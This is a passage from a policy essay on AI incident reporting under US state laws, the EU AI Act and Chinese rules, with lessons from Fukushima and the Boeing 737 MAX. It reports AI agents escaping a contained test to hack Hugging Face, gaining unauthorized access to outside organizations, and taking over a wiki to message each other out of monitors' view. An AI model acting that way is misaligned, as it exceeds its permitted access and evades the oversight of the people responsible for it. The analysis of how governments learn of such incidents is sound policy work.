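Supporters of preemption argue that companies can't reasonably follow fifty sets of rules. Trump made this argument in his December order, with particular concern for start-ups, according to the UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. Kevin Frazier warned a House Judiciary subcommittee in 2025 that "parochial" state laws could stall AI development while rival countries pushed ahead. The American Consumer Institute's *The AI Terrible Ten* calls existing state and local rules a "regulatory briar patch."

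DC Journal cites a count of 210 bills in 42 states in 2025 that could affect private AI development or use. But the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* examined the AI laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found growing agreement among them.

The complaint is especially weak against the three frontier laws. They use the same computing threshold and definition of an incident, and their heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes them as an apparently coordinated set, in which New York added an oversight office and Illinois added audits. A developer with a reportable incident would have to send the same short account to four offices. This would become burdensome only if many more states passed laws with different definitions.

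Security is a better argument for federal control, because each office that holds a copy of a sensitive report gives thieves another target. If every office had a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4% with four offices and about 39% with fifty.

The federal government also has powers to respond that the state reporting laws do not provide. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock criticized the improvised process, which gave Anthropic no chance to respond, but he also sees the episode as evidence that only the federal government can handle AI threats to national security. I see no conflict between that view and state reporting, since a state can keep a copy of a report while the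 federal government leads the response.

### Accepting federal reports instead

A state's own law can also let developers stop reporting to it. Under California's SB 53, once the state has designated a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent, a developer can choose to follow that instead and send its incident reports only to the federal government.

This arrangement spares engineers from filling out several forms while trying to contain an escaped model. It could also make voluntary guidance binding, because once a developer has chosen a designated federal document, failing to meet its standards violates SB 53, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty.

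The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA might qualify, because it defines an incident more broadly than California does. California's rule would then cover more incidents, but the state might never see a report made under it. Its attorney general could punish a developer for failing to report, but would have trouble discovering the failure.

The test for equivalence also concerns what the federal document requires, not what federal officials do with the reports. California must withdraw the designation if the federal standard becomes too weak, but the California Legislature's text does not require it to do so if the standard stays the same and officials ignore every report.

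New York accepts federal standards on similar terms, but the developer must send the state a copy of each report at the same time as it sends the original to federal authorities. Illinois has no such rule, and a developer there can satisfy the whole act by following a designated federal standard. Illinois accepts only federal standards that also require equivalent independent audits, which probably excludes the October guidance. But if Congress passed a strong reporting law that left state laws in place, Illinois would have to designate it, and the state's attorney general could stop receiving reports. Adding New York's copy rule would solve this with very little burden on developers.

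### A report of federal misuse

Suppose a White House official asks a developer for an unfiltered model to search for damaging material on federal judges, and the chief executive agrees. The company would have no reason to report this to a state. The request would probably not count as a critical safety incident. All three laws also exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk, and the official would describe the project as lawful.

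A state would therefore probably have to learn of it from an employee. SB 53 and the Illinois law protect staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents as part of their job, if they report a violation of the act or a specific danger of catastrophe. An engineer who removed the model's filters might not have that role, and the search for material on judges might not count as a specific danger of catastrophe. California's general whistleblower law offers broader protection to employees who report illegal conduct. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions of its own.

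If the employee did reach a state attorney general, the state would have four main options.

The attorney general could sue the developer under state privacy, hacking or consumer protection law. A company working under a federal official's direction can often move such a case to federal court. States also regularly sue federal agencies, but must show that the agency's conduct harmed the state or its interests. Prosecuting the official would be harder. In *In re Neagle* (1890), California had arrested a federal marshal for murder after he killed a man while protecting a Supreme Court justice. The Supreme Court upheld the marshal's release because he had acted as part of his duties. This immunity from state prosecution does not cover acts outside an official's lawful authority, so a federal judge would have to decide whether the search for material on judges was authorized.

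State attorneys general can generally subpoena records from companies they are investigating. Access logs could show who used the model and when. But a company is not allowed to give classified records to state investigators who lack clearance, and a classified contract could cover most of the evidence. Federal officials have even more protection from subpoenas. In *United States ex rel. Touhy v. Ragen* (1951), the Supreme Court held that a federal employee could not be punished for refusing a subpoena when his department's rules forbade him to comply.

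State officials may be able to make the contents of an incident report public. The state laws exempt these reports from public records requests, but that exemption does not by itself forbid an attorney general from describing the facts in a lawsuit. California and Illinois also let officials send reports to their legislatures after considering the risks to trade secrets and national security. New York's office may send them to any "governmental entities," which could include another state or a committee of Congress. Officials don't need a court's permission to publicize an incident, and publicity would probably worry an official who benefits from it more than a fine on the company would. But if the material were classified, whoever released it could face prosecution.

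A state could pass a law to widen its reporting duties or stop buying from the developer. But it cannot directly regulate how federal agencies operate, and legislation is slow. Four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, California had detailed proposals but no new law.

The laws also have limited reach. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it might not cover one that a company built in Texas and ran only on a secure network in Virginia. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

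States have far fewer people for this work than the federal government. Bullock estimates that even at its best, Illinois has only a small fraction of the capacity for complex interstate regulation that the federal government has at its worst. A state attorney general has experienced litigators, who may be more useful than AI engineers against a corrupt bargain, but the litigators would still need outside experts to interpret a model's logs.

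A state's economic interests may discourage it from acting. California collects income tax from many employees of the leading labs, and states compete for offices and data centers. A governor who relied on that revenue might hesitate to accuse a major employer of conspiring with the White House. New York and Illinois depend less on the headquarters of frontier developers, so they have somewhat more freedom to act.

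Party politics could strengthen or weaken the check. In 2026 all three states had Democratic governors and the president was a Republican, so state officials had political reasons to pursue federal misconduct, and perhaps to exaggerate it. They might be less eager under a Democratic president. Republican-led states would then have more reason to investigate but might not receive any reports. The Carnegie Endowment noted a frontier transparency bill from Sarah Lightner, a Republican state representative in Michigan. If a few Republican-led states passed similar laws, the state check would depend less on which party holds the White House.

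## European reporting and the value of telling several governments

State officials can defy a president, but federal judges can overrule them and federal agencies can classify the evidence they need. Foreign officials are harder for the federal government to stop. The European Union (EU) already requires the leading American developers to report serious incidents. In 2026, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach, which California officials said fell below the threshold in their own state's law.

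### The European duty

The EU's AI Act imposes a reporting duty on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk," meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely. Under the provision, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, these companies must track and document serious incidents and report the relevant facts and possible remedies to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay."

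The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would qualify. In a statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the EU threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

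Under the definition that DLA Piper (2025) quotes, a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The law firm notes that companies have criticized many of these terms as vague.

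The clause on fundamental rights could cover political misuse, which the American definitions mostly leave out. If an executive used a model to profile European voters in breach of privacy law, the company might have to report it even though nobody was hurt. The company could argue that deliberate use of a working model is not an "incident." The clause would also do little for American voters, whom EU law mostly does not protect.

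The act gives these companies no deadline in days, but the Code of Practice does for those that sign it.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

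The deadline runs from when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The first report must describe the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report analysing the root causes within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Signatories also agree to look for incidents, including in news coverage, police reports and social media. California does not require this.

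The Code lists senior management among possible insider threats, and it treats access to a model's weights by an "unauthorised actor" as a breach even if nobody is injured. An executive who secretly copied the weights could therefore trigger a report within five days, but a chief executive who had authorized her own access would not. Near misses need no separate report and appear only as background data in reports on incidents that caused harm.

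### The AI Office and its powers

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the act treats the two as the same body. No American president can dismiss the office's staff. But the Commission also promotes European AI and negotiates trade with the United States, so the officials who enforce the act work for an institution that wants other things from Washington and the companies.

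In 2025 the experts who led the drafting called the office's staff exceptional but too few. They wanted 100 people in its AI safety unit and 200 to implement the act as a whole, and complained that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. That last criticism may be out of date, because the office briefed an advisory forum in November on new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

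The Commission could do little with a report until its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. When it wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model that spring, a spokesman could say only that it would obtain access "if needed" after that date, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and remove a model from the European market. For models already on sale when the duties took effect in August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027 (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

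Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also fine a company for supplying incomplete information, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out, so a vague report could itself lead to a fine.

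### Did OpenAI have to report the breach?

The Hugging Face breach killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure, and Fischer and Presta conclude that it arguably falls outside the definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. OpenAI had a further reason to report the breach because it has signed the Code, which explicitly lists such breaches.

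The remaining doubt concerns the act's research exemption. It covers research, testing and development of models not yet on the market, but not real-world testing. MLex (2026) found it unclear how this applies to a model that escapes a contained test and attacks real systems.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the exemption probably puts the breach outside the reporting duty. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* argues that the duty applied because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. OpenAI, quoted by DW, said the breach involved both that model and a more capable one it had not released. OpenAI has also said that the unreleased model was mainly responsible.

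In the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. If OpenAI had tested only the unreleased model, without any released ones, the same attack might have fallen under the research exemption. Companies often run their riskiest tests before release, so the next escape could easily involve only unreleased models.

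The exemption could matter even more for a model that an executive never intends to sell. Kwon and Casper take the view that a developer can place a model on the market by using it internally. That reading would narrow the gap, but no court has ruled on it.

### Incidents that outsiders found first

OpenAI's other incidents suggest that it reads the duty narrowly. In September 2026 independent researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the case but that OpenAI had filed no formal report on it (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). If OpenAI's account is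 right, there may have been nothing serious to report.

In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. The Next Web reported that the Commission had confirmed receiving an incident report about the wiki, but Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it. Both outlets appear to rely on the same remarks by a Commission spokesman, so one may have misunderstood which incident he meant. The EU does not routinely publish these reports, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one about the wiki.

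Outside researchers discovered the wiki takeover, which neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had caught. Heavier fines would make a company less willing to hide an incident, but would help it notice one only by giving it more reason to look.

### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission acted on the Hugging Face report. OpenAI voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, as did Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) that the EU's first such requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

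In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk's newsletter, the questions included how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as failures to assess risks during internal research. This would avoid the dispute over reporting, since Article 55 separately requires companies to assess and reduce risks arising from a model's development. The companies could still argue that the research exemption also covers this duty.

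So far, the EU has come closer than California to meeting all five conditions for restraint. OpenAI reported the incident, and the office read the account closely enough to find it inadequate. The office has the power to act and appears willing to use it, but five months after the breach it had not announced any penalty or corrective order. GovAI also points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation of an incident or make developers share its lessons with one another. Policy groups and researchers sent EU leaders an open letter asking the EU to develop its own means of checking what companies tell it about computing power and test results.

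### Three recipients and one common failure

Suppose three governments receive the same report, and each has a 50% chance of acting on it. If they decide independently, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one acts (1 − 0.5³). Now suppose there is also a 40% chance that some shared pressure prevents all three from acting. The chance that at least one acts falls to 52.5% (0.6 × 0.875), barely better than the 50% chance from a single government free of that pressure.

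| Number of recipients | No common silencing | 20% chance of common silencing | 40% chance of common silencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 70% | 52.5% |
| 6 | 98% | 79% | 59% |

If three governments receive a report and there is a 40% chance that all of them are silenced together, doubling the number of recipients raises the chance that at least one speaks out by about 7 percentage points. Halving the chance that they are all silenced together raises it by 17.5 points. While that 40% chance remains, the chance that at least one speaks out cannot exceed 60%, however many governments receive the report. Sending a developer's report to one more government that Washington cannot easily influence would therefore do more good than sending it to three more that Washington can.

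These figures are illustrative and assume that the report is honest. Every government would be reading the same company's account, so a false one could mislead them all. In the worked example of the five conditions, an event was both reportable and truthfully reported 56% of the time. If the same rate applies here, the 52.5% falls to about 29%.

### What could silence several governments

Trade pressure is the best documented possibility. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission objecting to the draft Code of Practice. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies. In December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, from entering the United States for his role in European rules for online platforms.

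None of this shows that the Commission has softened its response to an AI incident. It published the Code in July 2025 despite the objections, and it is preparing to investigate two American companies. But it takes Washington into account. The *Financial Times*, as summarized by Uuk, reported that EU officials renewed their push for a global AI agreement after the November 2026 midterm elections, hoping that a weakened Trump would make one more likely. The Commission might also time an investigation around American politics.

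National governments could have more reason to stay quiet than the Commission, which runs no spy agency, because they rely on shared intelligence. Britain learned of the 2026 weaknesses in cryptography from the NSA, and a government that relies on such briefings has reason not to embarrass the agency that gives them. European countries also depend on American intelligence for their defense, so they could stay quiet about a US developer's report even if Washington didn't ask them to.

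Governments also increasingly rely on the same few models. In May 2026 OpenAI offered its cybersecurity tools to European policymakers and institutions, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*. The tools could help Europe defend itself and show its officials what the models can do, but they also give those officials a benefit they could lose. When the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, it showed that Washington could cut off foreign users almost immediately.

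Export controls might even stop a report from leaving the United States. They can cover technical information as well as products, so an administration that wanted to hide a capability could argue that a description of it was too sensitive to send abroad. The developer would then have to break either American or European law.

The AI Act also excludes AI systems that companies or governments use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, because EU member states insist on controlling those areas themselves. A general-purpose model with ordinary European customers would probably remain under the act, but an incident in a system built from it for the Pentagon might not be reportable. If an American official wanted a model to use against domestic opponents, calling the project a matter of national security could be enough to keep EU regulators from hearing about it.

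### Acting on a power grab in Washington

Suppose the Commission nevertheless received credible evidence that a developer's executives were helping American officials take power illegally. It could demand records from the company, fine it or remove its models from the European market. None of these measures would stop the company from running a model in the United States, and executives who expected to control the US government might consider a fine minor. The Commission could do more by passing the evidence to people with authority there, such as members of Congress, state attorneys general or judges.

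Any foreign role raises serious objections. Americans did not elect the Commission, and its officials could mistake a bitter but lawful political dispute for a coup. European governments might also exaggerate a threat to gain an advantage for their own companies. A warning from the Commission could help the people it accused by letting them portray their American opponents as agents of a foreign government.

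However, other countries would have to live with an American government that had escaped its own courts and legislature and controlled the strongest AI. Sharing accurate evidence is also a much smaller intervention than imposing sanctions. It seems reasonable for a foreign recipient to give the evidence privately to American institutions first, and to publish it only if they refused to act or appeared to be involved. This plan would need to exist beforehand, because EU confidentiality rules are written for trade secrets and inspections, and an official in a crisis would not know what the law allowed.

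### China's ruling party as the recipient

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required reporting of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Under China's 2023 measures on generative AI, a company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilize people must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. If the company finds illegal content, it must stop the model from producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

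General cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025 also require network operators to report a relatively serious incident within four hours, or within one hour if they operate critical infrastructure. The EU's shortest deadline is two days. The cybersecurity rules cover network failures and attacks, so they would apply to some AI incidents but not to every case of a model misbehaving.

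The Cyberspace Administration is also the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. The generative AI measures require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion of state power. The reports therefore help the party learn whether a model threatens its rule, as well as whether it endangers the public.

This arrangement is probably a stronger check on company executives than anything in Europe or the United States, because the authorities who receive the reports have sweeping powers and little patience with private rivals. In 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized them in a speech. The same episode shows why a Chinese developer might be afraid to report candidly. China also has no independent court or opposition party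 that could use the company's reports against the officials who received them.

Chinese rules on software flaws offer a closer parallel to the worries about the NSA. Since September 2021, companies have had to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws. The evidence is circumstantial, because Microsoft could observe the attacks but not how the hackers learned of each flaw. Quick reporting also helps manufacturers and the government repair products, which is the rule's stated purpose.

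One advantage of China's system is that the Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of the generative AI services it has registered, while California's reports stay confidential. But the 2023 measures do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so a private model available only to a few executives or party officials could escape the filing rules.

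### Agreements to share reports

No international agreement yet obliges governments to pass developers' incident reports to one another. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security comes closest. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on November 9, 2026, along with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, according to The Next Web. A company that broke the promise would face embarrassment but no fine. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

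UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further two weeks later, calling on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. His proposal could eventually include a reporting duty, but it does not create one. The same is true of Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board, which the open letter urged EU leaders to support. Either body might be less exposed to pressure from one government than a national regulator is, though the United States and China could weaken it by staying out.

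The international network of AI safety institutes, formed in 2024, already connects many of the officials who would understand a report. Its members, which include the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, test models together and compare methods. Participation is voluntary, and no member has to share what a developer tells it. The American member is the Commerce Department's testing center, so a report about misconduct by the US administration would reach that administration if it circulated through the whole network.

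The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a public monitor that collects incidents from news coverage. The OECD's entry on the breach, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), has a summary written by AI. The monitor helps people compare known events but would miss one that a company reported only in confidence. It could still give governments a common vocabulary. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), draft guidance on a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, is meant to match the OECD's reporting framework wherever possible.

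The AI Act itself contains a more practical tool. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) note that Article 78(5) lets the Commission and EU countries share confidential information with governments outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. They want the United States to sign one because the AI Office may soon hold information that American officials need. They add that most of the work of reporting goes into producing the report, so sharing it more widely takes little extra effort.

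Their argument is persuasive for accidents and cyberattacks. But if US officials were involved in a power grab, an agreement that sent every European report to Washington would warn them and give them time to pressure Brussels. The Commission could reduce that risk by signing separate agreements with Britain, Canada and Japan, and by keeping the right to withhold a report from any government whose officials it implicates.

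## Aviation and nuclear regulators that depended on the firms reporting to them

No government has received AI incident reports for long enough to show how its officials behave after years of dealing with the same few companies. Nuclear and aviation regulators have that history, and inquiries obtained internal records after disasters in Japan and aboard Boeing's 737 MAX. Both inquiries found regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it oversees instead of the public.

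### A letter about Fukushima

On July 3, 2000, an inspector who had worked for General Electric wrote to Japan's trade ministry, which both regulated and promoted nuclear power. He said the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had falsified reports about cracks at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and he gave his real name and address. Ministry officials told Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, that this was the first letter they had received under a new law protecting people who reported misconduct at nuclear plants.

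The day after the informant sent his report, the regulators asked TEPCO to check. The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002) reports that the company answered within hours that it could not confirm the problems. An inspection in September also found no problems. Modern Power Systems' *GE's involvement* gives one possible explanation, which is that TEPCO had destroyed the inspection records and repaired the equipment. Regardless of when TEPCO might have done this, the regulators gave it about two months' notice of the inspection by asking it first.

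The public learned of the allegations on August 29, 2002, almost 26 months after the letter. TEPCO had also edited videotapes to hide repairs to a cracked steam dryer, according to a newsletter hosted by NIRS, an anti-nuclear group. The regulators said they had not known whether they had the right to investigate and had needed time to protect the whistleblower, but officials had given his name to TEPCO.

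It is hard to tell how much of this was collusion. Modern Power Systems reports that the regulators stayed in contact with the inspector and that he gave them another lead, which they would hardly have wanted if they meant to bury the case. But *TEPCO, Credibility, and the Japanese Crisis* cites a report in the newspaper *Yomiuri* that the ministry had conspired with TEPCO to bury it. Timidity or legal confusion could explain the delay, but not why officials revealed the inspector's name.

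TEPCO's president and chairman resigned. Hanaoka's *Social acceptance of nuclear power generation* reports that the company also had to stop reactors for new inspections, which left the Tokyo region close to a power shortage in the summer of 2003. A ministry responsible for the electricity supply therefore had a reason not to inspect the plants too closely. In January 2007 TEPCO admitted to nearly 200 falsifications at three nuclear plants between 1977 and 2002. Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants* notes that the three-year limit for punishing them had passed.

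### The tsunami warnings

In 2001 the ministry moved its nuclear regulators into a new Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, but kept the agency inside the ministry. Officials could move from regulating nuclear power to promoting it, and some later joined the utilities. In 2011 the ministry disclosed that 68 of its former officials had taken jobs at power companies over the previous half century.

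On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, which interviewed 1,167 people. Its July 2012 report called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

In the early 1990s Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate government body that advised on safety rules, told utilities that they did not need to plan for a long loss of power, then asked them to write the justification. A long loss of power destroyed the Fukushima Daiichi reactors in 2011.

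The Diet's commission also found that TEPCO and the safety agency had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant could cut off all electricity. The agency knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this but gave it no specific instructions. In 2008 TEPCO's analysts, using a government earthquake forecast, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters. The main reactor buildings stood 10 meters above the sea. TEPCO's managers asked for more study and did not give the regulators this figure until March 7, 2011, four days before the disaster.

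By then a report could not have helped, but late reporting explains only part of the failure, because the regulators had known of the general danger for five years. Earlier action might not have been enough either. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable to evacuees, because a seawall designed around the forecast would probably not have stopped the much larger tsunami that came. One of the four judges dissented. The Diet's commission had considered a wider range of precautions, such as backup power, that could have limited the damage even if the plant flooded.

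### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers choose some of their own employees to check designs on its behalf. Boeing paid the salaries of its delegates while they represented the government. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification work on the 737 MAX to them, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reports that 47 FAA employees oversaw about 1,500 Boeing delegates, or roughly 32 each.

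The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward to keep them off the ground. In some maneuvers this made the nose pitch up too easily, which could cause the wings to lose lift. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the plane and the oncoming air.

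On October 29, 2018, that sensor failed on Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, the same sequence killed 157 people on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces what Boeing knew about the software and what reached the FAA.

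| Date | Inside Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and calls the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that Boeing shared the result |
| June 2013 | Staff agree to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid more certification work and pilot training; a delegate concurs | No evidence that the delegate told the agency |
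| December 2015 | A delegate asks whether MCAS is vulnerable to the failure of one sensor | Boeing and the delegate do not pass on the concern |
| March 2016 | Managers approve a more powerful MCAS | Hours later, officials unaware of the change let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| August 2017 | Boeing reports to its supplier that a sensor warning does not work on most MAX planes; a delegate accepts a fix in 2020 | Boeing does not acknowledge the fault until after the first crash |

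FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. At least four Boeing employees who acted as the FAA's delegates knew that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds, and none of them told the agency. Boeing argued that no rule required it to share the result. The committee accepted this and concluded that there should be such a rule.

Boeing also had money at stake. If the FAA had required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines at least $1 million for each MAX it delivered. The total could have been $200 million to nearly $400 million, depending on how many planes Southwest bought. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements. It paid a criminal fine of $243.6 million, about what it might have lost on the Southwest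 contract alone. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots.

### What the FAA did with its own engineers' warnings

An inspector general's report covered by Insurance Journal (2020) found that FAA flight-test staff knew Boeing had increased the range of MCAS, while the official who approved the related changes said nobody had mentioned it. A company can therefore give information to a regulator without informing the person who needs it.

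The House committee also describes cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing after the agency's own specialists had concluded that a design was potentially unsafe and broke the rules. One case concerned lightning protection on the 787 Dreamliner. In a draft internal survey from 2020, 49% of the FAA safety staff who responded did not believe that the agency would address safety concerns, and 34% gave fear of retribution as a reason for not reporting them. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the Boeing delegates who responded said they perceived "undue pressure."

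The most damaging evidence is an FAA analysis from December 2018, between the two crashes, which estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had warned pilots after the first crash and expected a software repair, so it let the planes keep flying. It grounded them three days after the second crash, by which time China, the EU and Canada had already done so. In December 2018 the FAA already had the information, understood it well enough to estimate the deaths, and had clear legal power to act.

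Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the rules. The Transportation Department's inspector general agreed that it had, but the office's report *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the delegates were not adequately independent. A Republican-led inquiry by the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, and that senior FAA officials may have obstructed the inspector general.

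Delegation is defensible. Boeing's engineers know its planes better than any outsider, and the FAA's acting chief told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Flying in the United States had also become very safe under this system. The MAX case suggests that a regulator that delegates still needs enough of its own experts to notice when a delegate has left something out.

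### Separating promotion from regulation

Congress had tried to deal with this conflict in nuclear power decades earlier. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to another agency.

The new regulator had its first major failure within five years. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut off emergency cooling. The plant was running at low power and escaped damage. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer and an inspector at the commission both raised concerns, but nobody sent other plants a clear warning. In March 1979 much the same sequence of events partly melted a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional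 philosophy still influenced the work of the commission, many of whose staff had come from the agency it replaced.

Japan made a similar change in September 2012, when it replaced the safety agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. Five commissioners lead the authority, which is attached to the environment ministry instead of the trade ministry. A "no return" rule is meant to stop its staff from going back to agencies that promote nuclear power.

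The authority has been willing to rule against operators. It barred TEPCO from running its largest plant from 2021 to 2023 because of security failures, and in 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because of a possible active fault beneath it. In January 2026 it halted its review of the Hamaoka plant after a whistleblower's tip led to evidence that the operator, Chubu Electric, had manipulated earthquake data. The whistleblower got a much better response than the inspector did in 2000, but the reviewers had not detected the manipulation before the tip.

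The separation has weakened since the government decided to rely more on nuclear power. In 2023 the authority voted four to one to accept a plan that let some reactors run for more than 60 years and moved decisions on operating lifetimes to the trade ministry. The dissenting commissioner objected that no new scientific finding had prompted the change. The majority replied that lifetime was a question of energy policy and that the authority would still inspect old reactors for safety.

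American nuclear regulators have faced more open pressure. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and in June he fired one of its members, Christopher Hanson, without giving a specific cause. Supporters of the order argue that slow, overcautious licensing helped stop the United States from building reactors, and a regulator that blocks useful plants does cause harm. But the firing may have a more lasting effect than the deadline, which can be repealed, because the remaining commissioners may be wary of displeasing the president in later decisions.

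The FAA's history shows the risk of relying on a formal separation between regulating an industry and promoting it. In 1996, long before Boeing designed the MAX, Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote the aviation industry. The agency still depended on Boeing's employees and knowledge, and FAA managers still sided with the company.

### Investigators who cannot regulate

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but writes no safety rules, so it can criticize the FAA without criticizing its own decisions. Congress created it inside the Transportation Department in 1967 and made it fully independent in 1975. At most three of its five members may belong to the same party.

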